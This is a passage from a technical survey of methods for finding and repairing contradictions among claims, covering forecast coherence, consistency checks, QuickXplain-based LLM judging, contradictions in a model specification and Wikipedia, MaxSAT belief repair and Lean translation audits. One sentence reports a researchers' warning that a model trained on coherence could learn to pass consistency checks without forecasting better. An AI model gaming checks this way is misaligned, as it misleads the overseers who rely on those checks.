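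### Probabilities from separate components

Averaging avoids the contradiction about the drug. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the panel gives pain relief a probability of 2/3, better sleep 2/3 and both together 1/3. The chance of at least one benefit is then

2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1,

so the probabilities are coherent. The contradiction appears only if the panel rounds each probability to a yes or a no. Averages of coherent probabilities are always coherent, because coherent probabilities form a convex region, the kind that Helly's theorem covers. The experts' figures for GDP do not, since the rule that links them involves multiplication.

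Averaging requires every judge to answer every question. A system needs fewer answers if it sends each question to one component, such as a model that specialises in the subject. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied what happens when such a system combines the answers.

Suppose one component gives the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrats 60%, and one of the two must win. Someone who trusted both figures would think it fair to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the Republicans win, and the same for a similar ticket on the Democrats. They would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whoever won. A set of bets that is certain to lose money is called a Dutch book. Probabilities are open to a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent, a result that goes back to Bruno de Finetti's work in 1937.

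Kotawala measures incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. For 0.6 and 0.6, these are 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

The drug in the first section had probabilities of 70% for less pain, 60% for better sleep and 20% for both. The nearest coherent probabilities are about 66.7%, 56.7% and 23.3%, at a distance of about 0.06.

Kotawala proved that coherence within each component guarantees coherence overall only if no rule restricts how one component's answers combine with another's. If one component estimates the chance of pain relief and another the chance of better sleep, any two probabilities are consistent. If a third estimates the chance of both, some combinations of the three estimates are inconsistent, and the components can still produce them.

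### How often the answers conflict

To find out how often this happens, Kotawala used four mid-sized models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model forecast every question in a group, and software adjusted its answers to make them coherent. The system then picked one model at random for each question and used only that model's answer. Any incoherence in the result therefore came from combining the answers. There were 469 groups, each with four random assignments, which makes 1,876 in total:

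| Questions in the group | Share incoherent |
|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% |

These shares count even tiny violations. When Kotawala repeated the test on groups with exactly one true outcome, using larger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% of the groups were incoherent but only 43% had a distance above 0.05. The average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Disagreement between models explained only part of the distance. When separate runs of a single model answered the questions, between 22% and 60% of it remained, depending on the type of group.

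The repair replaces the answers with the nearest coherent ones. For several outcomes that exclude each other, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each until they add up to 1. If the stated rule holds, the repaired answers are never further from the true probabilities overall, though they may not be much closer. Suppose the true chances in the election are 90% and 10%. Changing 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% reduces the squared distance from the truth only from 0.34 to 0.32.

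Kotawala also simulated 1,770 bets with known results. When the bettor divided a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the stated probabilities, the repair raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, equivalent to a payoff about 12% higher. The gain came from the less coherent half of the bets, as the other half needed almost no repair. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one correct outcome, the gain was 0.168. Other bettors gained only 0.006, which was not clearly different from zero, because their rules had already corrected most of the incoherence before they placed any money. The harm from incoherence therefore depends heavily on how people or software later use the probabilities.

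Three other remedies worked less well on groups with exactly one true outcome:

| Remedy | Average distance | Share still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each model web search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each model about the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another model combine the answers | 0.028 | 15% |
| Use the nearest coherent answers | 0 | 0% |

Kotawala tested the search results and the prompts on only 30 groups, where the average distance without a remedy was 0.260. The search results did not help in 20 of those groups. The prompts and the combining model reduced incoherence a lot on average but made some groups worse, often ones that were already nearly coherent.

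The comparison favours the mathematical repair because it received an exact list of the rules, while the models had to infer them from text. An agent built on a leading reasoning model, with tools for delegating questions and submitting answers, gave no incoherent results in 200 attempts, but it made nearly seven calls per question. The repair took about a millisecond and no extra calls. As with database rules, someone first has to state how the questions are related. Kotawala leaves extracting those relations from free text to future work.

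### Consistency checks for forecasters

One way to get the relations is to write questions that are related by design. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where nobody knows the right answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to forecast sports records in successive years, the forecasts sometimes reversed direction, which records cannot do.

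The same approach found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Some rotations and reflections of a board without pawns don't change the game, but in one case, such a transformation shifted the program's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. In 200,000 random positions, only 0.6% had evaluations that differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Searching for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

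Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into an automatic test with ten checks. They took questions from prediction websites and news articles, and had GPT-4o write related ones. For example, it might combine "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?" into questions about "P and Q" and "P or Q". A model scored how relevant the original questions were to each other, to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice production grows. Another model call checked that the new questions had the intended relation. The forecaster then answered each question separately.

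Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, with the forecasts as the starting prices in a simulated market. If the forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The trading measure is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, although both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.1 and have the same distance on Kotawala's measure. The trading measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small absolute error can make an event seem many times more or less likely than it is.

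On the questions from prediction websites, even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave forecasts for an event and its opposite that failed the check 58% of the time.

To see whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A lower score is better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

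| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P or Q" fits P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "P and Q" fits P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same, with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

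Checks of conditional probabilities, which involve at least three questions, predicted accuracy best. Comparing an event with its opposite predicted accuracy on one set of questions but not the other. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation between the Brier score and errors on a general knowledge test was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the combined result. The study covered only a few forecasters, all based on models from 2024.

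Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generated related questions, answered them, and adjusted its forecast to remove the guaranteed profit. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its Brier score. Kotawala's repair improved the Brier score by an average of 0.018, perhaps because it usually combined answers from different models, which conflict more and so leave more to correct.

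A forecaster that knows nothing can also be consistent. If it answers 50% to every question, it passes the checks on opposites and rewording. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model rewarded for coherence during training might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

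## Asking a language model to find conflicts in a set of claims

Database rules and probability checks both need someone to state how the claims are related. A language model can instead read the claims as written and judge whether they could all be true. A checker can give the model two claims at a time, the whole set at once, or a series of subsets, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers.

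Pairwise checks miss the conflict in the trial report, and a list of 30 claims requires 435 of them. A whole-set check takes one call, but the answer "inconsistent" doesn't show which claims conflict. The third approach, a search through subsets, is meant to locate the conflict without testing every possible group.

### How QXR works

He and colleagues built this kind of search into a system called QXR, which repeats three steps:

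1. **Detect.** The judge reads all the claims and answers "consistent" or "inconsistent". If they are consistent, QXR stops.
2. **Locate.** An algorithm called QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, asks the judge about chosen subsets until it has narrowed the claims down to one minimal inconsistent set.
3. **Delete.** QXR removes a hitting set, which contains at least one claim from every conflict it has just located. It then returns to the first step.

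QXR can also work on several groups of claims at once, such as one group per hospital. It then finds one conflict in each inconsistent group and searches for a few deletions that break all of these conflicts. The experiments used the whole set as a single group, so each round found one conflict and deleted one claim from it.

Locating the conflict is the difficult step. Suppose the four trial claims are mixed with four harmless ones:

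1. The trial took place in Norway.
2. 120 people enrolled.
3. The drug was a tablet.
4. 85 people completed the trial.
5. 30 people dropped out.
6. All the participants were adults.
7. Everyone who enrolled either completed the trial or dropped out.
8. A university paid for the trial.

Splitting the list in half and searching whichever half is inconsistent would miss the conflict. Each half has only two of the four conflicting claims, so claims 1–4 are consistent, and so are claims 5–8. Splitting the halves further and searching each piece separately would not find the conflict either.

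QuickXplain solves this by using one half as background while it searches the other. It first searches claims 5–8, giving the judge claims 1–4 as well, to find which of the later claims are needed to complete the conflict. It then searches claims 1–4 with only those later claims as background.

Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, proves that this always yields a minimal inconsistent set if the judge makes no mistakes. Rodler's version of the algorithm needs 13 calls for the list above:

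| Call | Claims shown to the judge | Consistent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | No | There is a conflict |
| 2 | 1–4 | Yes | It needs something from 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–6 | Yes | It needs 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 1–7 | No | Keep 7, drop 8 |
| 5 | 1–4, 7 | Yes | It also needs 5 or 6 |
| 6 | 1–5, 7 | No | Keep 5, drop 6 |
| 7 | 5, 7 | Yes | It also needs something from 1–4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | Yes | It needs 3 or 4 |
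| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | Yes | Keep 4 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | No | Drop 3 |
| 11 | 4, 5, 7 | Yes | It also needs 1 or 2 |
| 12 | 1, 4, 5, 7 | Yes | Keep 2 |
| 13 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | No | Drop 1 |

QXR then deletes one of the four claims, and a fourteenth call confirms that the remaining seven claims are consistent. The number of calls depends on the order of the list. If the four trial claims had come first, QuickXplain would have found them in eight calls.

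For a list this short, a simpler method is cheaper. It leaves out each claim in turn and drops it for good if the rest are still inconsistent, which takes nine calls including the first. QuickXplain is better for long lists with small conflicts. According to *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), it needs at most about

2*k*(log₂(*s*/*k*) + 1)

calls to find a conflict of *k* claims among *s*. For a conflict of four claims, the methods compare as follows:

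| Claims in the list | Comparing all pairs | Leaving out one at a time | QuickXplain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 9 | 16 |
| 30 | 435 | 31 | 31 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 101 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,001 | 72 |

### When the judge is wrong

A single wrong answer from the judge can make the search return the wrong conflict. Suppose that in call 3 the judge mistakenly finds claims 1–6 inconsistent. QuickXplain then drops claims 7 and 8 as unnecessary and returns claims 1–6 as the conflict, even if every later answer is right. That set includes three harmless claims and omits claim 7, which is essential. QXR might then delete the claim about Norway, find that the remaining claims are still inconsistent, and start again. It can recover this way, but it loses a valid claim and uses more calls. Asking the same judge to confirm the result may not help, because it has already given the wrong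 answer about those six claims. He and colleagues suggest that a mix of different judges might be more robust, but they have not tested this.

Missing the conflict in the first call is a worse mistake, because then the search never starts. QXR begins and ends by checking the whole set, so it can help locate a conflict only if the judge first detects one in the full list.

### Results on sets of about 30 claims

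He and colleagues compared QXR with direct judging, in which a model reads a whole list of claims once and returns the largest set that can all be true together. They made the lists from two fact-checking datasets. VitaminC is based on small Wikipedia edits that change a fact, and its lists each had 24–32 claims with two to six planted contradictions. FEVER pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and its lists averaged 34 claims.

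These are the shares of valid claims that each method kept, for five of the seven models:

| Judge | VitaminC, direct | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, direct | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0% | 99.0% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60.3% | 97.8% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

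Asking a model to judge the whole list of claims directly usually removed the contradictions, but it also deleted many valid claims. QXR kept more valid claims in every case except Claude Opus 4.6 on FEVER, where direct judging did slightly better.

Strangely, Opus 4.6 did worse on VitaminC than if it had returned every list unchanged. That would have kept all the valid claims, and about 86% of the claims kept would have been valid. Instead, it kept 57% of the valid claims, and 65% of the claims it kept were valid. He and colleagues suggest that VitaminC is harder because its contradictions depend on small details. The answer format may also have contributed. Direct judging required the model to copy out the full text of every claim it kept, while QXR needed only a one-word answer. If the scoring program couldn't read some answers or match them to the original claims, the model would have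 seemed to delete many claims.

Other prompts for direct judging, such as asking the model to reason step by step, mostly had the same problem on a subset of VitaminC. But with a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 93% of the valid claims in that subset, and its overall score nearly matched QXR's on the full dataset.

He and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, using passages retrieved for questions on which the sources disagree. QXR kept more of the valid passages with all five models they tested, but with three of them it also kept more bad ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the share of valid passages kept rose from 81% to 85%, while the share of kept passages that were valid fell from 96% to 89%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether losing a valid passage or keeping a bad one does more harm.

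QXR needs many more calls than direct judging. A VitaminC list had about four separate conflicts, and by the formula above, locating each one could take up to 19 calls, or nearly 80 in all.

These scores don't show whether the methods deleted the false claims, because deleting either of two contradictory claims counts as correct. He and colleagues note that QXR could give each claim a weight, so that it would prioritize deleting those from less reliable sources.

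The VitaminC results are also weak evidence about conflicts like the one in the trial report. Each planted conflict consisted of a claim and its contradiction, so comparing all pairs of claims could have found it. In FEVER, each conflict was between a false claim and the evidence against it, and He and colleagues give no separate results for conflicts among more than two statements.

### Conflicts of three or more claims

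Song, Son and Lee (2025) tested some conflicts among more than two statements in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*. One of their examples has three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. In the first of the two datasets they built, every inconsistent set contains two answers that contradict each other, such as two different colours for the same desk. In the second, some sets have conflicts that a judge can find only by considering at least three sentences together.

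They scored GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent sets:

| GPT-4o's method | Conflicts between two answers | Some larger conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| Reading the whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |

Comparing pairs did only slightly better on the second dataset than a judge that called every set inconsistent, which would score 0.416. It did badly even on the first dataset, where each conflict can be found by looking at a single pair. The procedure rejects a set if any pair seems contradictory, so one false alarm is enough to reject a consistent set.

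Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to score whole sets of claims. It reached 0.981 on the second dataset after training on similar examples, but only 0.432 after training on the first dataset alone. Training on contradictory pairs apparently did not prepare it to spot larger conflicts, although the two datasets also differ in subject and style.

Newer models may be much better at this. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where imaginary places lie relative to each other. Each description had as many relations as places, enough to form a loop like the earlier ring of hospitals. GPT-4o reported a contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. However, the test had no consistent descriptions, so a model that always reported a contradiction would have scored 100%.

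Some large conflicts are harder to find than others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models, including o3 and Grok-4, on writing proofs about sets of logical statements. The models were good at spotting small, local contradictions but struggled when the contradiction depended on a count or on whether a total was odd or even. The ring of hospitals is an odd-or-even conflict, and the conflict in the trial report depends on a sum, though a very short one. Stronger models are now available, so these results may be out of date.

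Good test cases are also hard to write. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, had a language model write sets of three documents in which the third makes the other two incompatible. In one set, the first states that the Smiths always take a tropical holiday in winter, the second that they enjoy skiing every winter, and the third that they take only one holiday a year. Two expert annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 such sets.

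Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the conflicts are subtle, but some of them may not be conflicts. The Smiths could ski near their home, for example. Another published example has two identical descriptions of an artist and a third document stating that he devotes all his time to his work, and all three could easily be true. The models in this study rarely raised false alarms but missed many of the contradictions. If some of the test cases contain no contradiction, the models' true miss rate was probably lower than measured.

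### Contradictory rules for a language model

Real documents avoid the problem of artificial test cases, but nobody knows in advance how many conflicts they contain. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave.

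One rule forbids a model from changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Another requires code meant for use to run without syntax errors in most cases. Suppose a user submits code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code in return. Fixing the error breaks the first rule, and leaving it breaks the second. The two rules and the request form a minimal inconsistent set of three. Someone comparing only the rules could easily miss the conflict, because it doesn't arise for most requests.

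Their system, VeriSpec, searches for such cases in three stages:

1. It divides the document into 405 rules, each with the examples and exceptions needed to interpret it.
2. It sorts them by topic into 32 groups of 5–26 rules. Rules in a group all have the same level of authority, because the document already settles conflicts between levels. Comparing every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 calls.
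3. Claude Opus 5 reads each group five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a specific situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing in the context resolves the conflict.

This produced 13 candidates, of which two human reviewers confirmed five. The model calls cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed conflict, not counting the reviewers' time. Xie and colleagues reported the five conflicts to OpenAI, which began discussing them internally. They also tried five other methods with the same model:

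| Method | Candidates | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| A coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Section by section, original text | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Section by section, extracted rules | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, without its standard of proof | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Having the model read the whole document at once didn't help because it would flag a tension between two passages but miss a nearby exception that resolved it. In one case, it reported that a permission to transform text contradicted the bans on certain content, although the passage states that the permission still applies to restricted content. Reading section by section cost slightly more than VeriSpec and missed conflicts between rules in different sections. The topic groups brought such rules together,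 and the standard of proof removed most false alarms.

The comparison is limited because the single prompt cost less than a tenth as much as VeriSpec and might have found something with a larger budget. Some of the confirmed conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. One rule requires the model to follow creative requests without imposing a point of view, and another requires it to condemn human rights violations when answering questions about them. But a request for fiction is arguably not such a question, in which case the rules don't conflict.

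### Contradictions across Wikipedia

Wikipedia is far too large for a single prompt, so a checker must first find the passages that might conflict. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, describes CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact and looks for anything in the encyclopedia that contradicts it. A language model searches for relevant passages and uses the results to decide what to search for next. It can take up to ten steps, and each search returns 15 passages. It can also look up the difference between people or things with similar names, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. CLAIRE then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and a person makes the final decision.

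For example, a Wikipedia table dated the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, but that was the year the first duke was born. He received the title in 1515. An ordinary fact-checker may stop when it finds the table, since the table supports the claim. CLAIRE keeps searching and finds the later date in the text of an article about the title.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from the November 2024 English Wikipedia to estimate how common such conflicts are. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as inconsistent, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6–5.0%). The real rate is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some conflicts.

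Semnani and colleagues' rates by subject are hard to reconcile with their overall rate of 3.3%. They report 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society, and what they describe as markedly lower rates of 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. All five are well above the overall rate. The figures can all be right if most of the sample came from other subjects with very low rates, or if the researchers calculated the overall and subject rates differently. The researchers don't explain the difference in the main text, and a reader who looks up each figure separately would not notice it.

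Semnani and colleagues then built a test set of 955 facts, about a third of which contradict something else in Wikipedia. With GPT-4o as the judge, they compared CLAIRE with two simpler methods that run one search for each fact. The measure is again AUC, on which guessing scores 50%:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 75.1% |
| One search, all passages judged together | 73.0% |
| One search, each passage judged separately | 72.2% |

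Judging the passages together worked hardly better than judging them one at a time, possibly because of the kinds of conflicts in the test set. More than half were differences between numbers, often years that were off by one, and fewer than 3% were contradictions that readers had to infer. The researchers chose facts for the set by searching for passages that seemed to contradict them, so they probably missed most conflicts that appear only when several passages are combined.

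Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from claims that needed more context. It treated people who shared a name as the same person, compared figures from different years, and flagged rounded numbers and translated titles as contradictions. It was still useful to people who could check its results. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots. But the study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

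### Long stories and scientific papers

In a long text written by one model, passages that are far apart may contradict each other. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000–10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. Another model, o4-mini, picked out passages that might cause problems and compared them in pairs. In one story, the name on a patient's medical record is Michael Johnson, but the name on his identity card is Robert Wilson.

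The checker found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Older and smaller models had up to 3.7. The number of contradictions per story grew roughly in proportion to the story's length. The checker compares passages in pairs, so these counts leave out conflicts that appear only when three passages are combined. For example, it would miss a character who leaves at noon, travels for five hours and arrives at three if those facts appeared in three different chapters.

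Scientific papers are a harder test because the conflicting information may be in a figure or table. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had noticed in 353 machine learning papers. Mismatches between a figure and the text were among the most common. In one of its tasks, a model sees the relevant parts of a paper and chooses which of four descriptions of the inconsistency is right. This tests whether the model understands the conflict but not whether it can find it in the full paper, as a checker must.

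Human-made lists of conflicts may also be incomplete. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer described earlier, models did much better at finding known contradictions when they read only the relevant passages. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports that in two of those passages, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also found six contradictions that the human reader missed. A test that treated the human list as complete would have counted all six as false alarms.

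## Translating claims into logic for a solver or proof checker

A language model that looks for conflicts has to understand what the claims mean and also work out whether they can all be true. Ordinary software does the second job very reliably once the claims are in a formal language. Some systems therefore use a language model only to translate the claims into formulas, and pass these to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying every formula at once. The trial report becomes

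*e* = 120, *c* = 85, *d* = 30, *c* + *d* = *e*,

where *e* people enrolled, *c* completed the trial and *d* dropped out. A solver such as Microsoft's Z3 finds immediately that no values fit, and it can list the formulas that conflict. QXR needs many calls to a fallible judge to do the same.

The solver can only use what the model writes down. Many reports would not state that everyone either completed the trial or dropped out, because readers take it for granted. If the model also omits it, the other three formulas are consistent and the solver accepts them. A rule written in advance would supply this assumption even when the model leaves it out.

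### Choosing which claim to give up

Weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) finds a repair as well as a conflict. Every claim and rule has a weight, and the solver looks for the assignment of true and false values that minimizes the total weight of the claims and rules it violates.

Suppose a model reads a patient's file and forms three beliefs:

| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The patient took the drug | 0.9 |
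| The patient is allergic to the drug | 0.8 |
| The patient had no reaction | 0.6 |

Suppose there are three beliefs about a patient, that she is allergic to a drug, that she took it, and that she had no reaction. Under a rule with a weight of 1, anyone who is allergic to the drug and takes it has a reaction. Any two of the beliefs are consistent with the rule, but all three together are not. The solver can break the rule for a penalty of 1, or flip one belief for a penalty equal to its confidence. Flipping the belief that she had no reaction carries the smallest penalty, 0.6, so in the solver's solution she had a reaction.

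The least certain belief is not always the one to flip. Suppose the model also believes, with confidence 0.5, that the patient needed no treatment, and under a second rule of weight 1, every reaction needs treatment. Accepting a reaction now means flipping two beliefs, for a total penalty of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Flipping the allergy belief instead has a smaller penalty of 0.8.

*BeliefBank* (2021) applied this method to a language model's answers. It stored each answer with the model's confidence, such as 0.9 for "a poodle is a dog", and used the Z3 solver to flip the answers that clashed most with the others. It also gave the model some of the stored beliefs as context for new questions. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an earlier account of the project, explains that the solver has to balance satisfying the rules against leaving the model's answers unchanged.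 The researchers set this balance with a scaling factor tuned on separate data.

The researchers had to supply the rules themselves. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, instead got its rules from a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A MaxSAT solver then chose among several candidate answers to each question to find the most compatible set. This made the method usable on new subjects, but the second model compared only two sentences at a time. It would find no contradiction between any two of the three beliefs about the patient, so the solver would have no conflict to resolve.

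In both systems, the repair depends on how accurate the confidences are. If a model is wrong with high confidence, the solver can flip a correct answer.

### Claims and evidence in one graph

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) replaces true and false with probabilities and adds outside evidence. Like FActScore, it splits a text into claims and retrieves passages about each. A language model then rates how strongly a passage supports or contradicts a claim. These links form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to calculate the probability that each claim is true given all the passages. Claims start at 50%, and passages start at 99% because the system treats its sources as reliable.

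In one of their examples, one passage supports a claim with strength 0.8 and another contradicts it with strength 0.9. If both passages are right, the weight for the claim being true is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight for its being false is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of the claim is then

0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31.

Allowing for the 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises the claim's probability to 0.32. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59. Unlike FActScore, the system is designed for sources that conflict.

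Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, whose claims human annotators had already labelled. The biographies had 31 claims on average, and the system retrieved up to three passages for each claim. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B, along with the largest number of comparisons that an average biography could need:

| Method | F1 | Average error in the share of supported claims | Model calls, at most |
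|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 0.73 | 0.16 | 31 |
| Each claim linked to its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 | 93 |
| Each claim linked to all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 | 2,883 |
| The same, with passages linked to each other | 0.83 | 0.11 | about 11,400 |

The improvement came from comparing each claim with passages the system had retrieved for other claims. The most resource-intensive version did no better, because most of the links it found were between passages with the same content. On four other datasets, which had no human labels, the system scored close to its competitors.

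FactReasoner evaluates all the links together, but each link joins only two texts, and no link joins two claims. Each of the four trial claims has a passage that supports it, so the report would probably pass. To catch the conflict, the model would have to write a formula that covers all the figures, like the equations at the start of this section.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians face the same problem when they divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that they prove separately. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, solves this problem within the proof. When a proof uses a lemma, Lean requires a proof that the lemma's assumptions hold for the objects it is applied to, and every term keeps the definition it had when the lemma was proved.

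The report that combined March completions with June dropouts would fail this test. In Lean, the number of people who had completed the trial would depend on the date, so the March and June figures would be different objects. A lemma about the total on a single date would not apply to figures from two dates. Lean can therefore check lemmas one at a time without missing errors in how they combine, because checking each step includes checking how it connects to the others.

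But Lean does not check that the assumptions of a theorem can all be true at once. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If someone entered the four trial claims as assumptions, Lean would accept a proof that the drug cures every disease.

People and models can introduce contradictory assumptions by accident when they translate mathematics. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise about two permutations, or rearrangements of a set. The text assumes that no element is moved by both, and that doing one after the other leaves everything where it started. The Lean version replaces the first assumption with the claim that exactly one of the permutations moves each element. But if one permutation undoes the other, they must move the same elements, so the two assumptions contradict each other. The theorem is valid in Lean but applies to no actual permutations.

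### Checking the translation

A faulty translation does more damage in a long document, because later proofs can build on it. FYAN translates a document theorem by theorem, in an order that lets each proof use earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues added an audit that compares each Lean statement with the original text before the system tries to prove it:

1. A language model breaks the original statement into its logical parts, quoting the text for each, before it sees the Lean version. A separate call reviews the result.
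2. Software divides both versions into objects, assumptions and conclusions.
3. The model matches the parts and describes any differences.
4. Software grades each match from 0 to 3, and the lowest grade becomes the grade of the whole statement.

If the text assumes that *x* > 0 and *x* < 1, but the Lean version contains only *x* > 0, the software finds no match for *x* < 1 and records an omission. A grade of 2 or 3 means the versions are the same or obviously equivalent. A grade of 1 means they differ, but a proof of the Lean version would also prove the original, for example because the Lean version assumes less. The system normally sends statements graded 1 back for repair, though it can be set to accept them if it also proves in Lean that one version implies the other.

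The researchers compared the audit with a single question to the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about whether the translation was faithful. The test had 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled as mistranslations. Zhao and colleagues also relabelled the statements by a stricter standard, which rejects any translation whose equivalence to the text takes an argument to establish:

| Labels | Method | Mistranslations caught | Missed | False alarms |
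|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One question | 82.0% | 27 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Original | Audit | 87.3% | 19 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Stricter | One question | 63.6% | 75 of 206 | 0 of 94 |
| Stricter | Audit | 77.7% | 46 of 206 | 10 of 94 |

On the original labels, the audit's small lead in catching mistakes came partly from failed runs. In ten cases it produced no valid record, which counted as a rejection. Counting those cases as acceptances would reduce its detection rate to 82.7%, almost the same as for the single question. The audit also cost about 20 times as much. The stricter labels favour the audit more, but they follow the standard its software was built to enforce. The wording of the single question included much the same standard, but the model mostly did not apply it.

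The audit seems most useful for errors in structure. Of the 22 statements that it alone judged correctly on the original labels, six had errors in scope, quantification or intervals. (The single question was alone in being right on 45.) Zhao and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with an exercise from outside the test, in which the first five terms of a series add up to 70. The terms are *a*, *a* + *d*, *a* + 2*d* and so on, so the correct equation is

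5*a* + 10*d* = 70.

A missing pair of brackets in the Lean version left part of the formula outside the sum, giving 5*a* + *kd* = 70, where *k* could be any number. The model accepted this when it judged the whole statement, but the audit found the faulty assumption.

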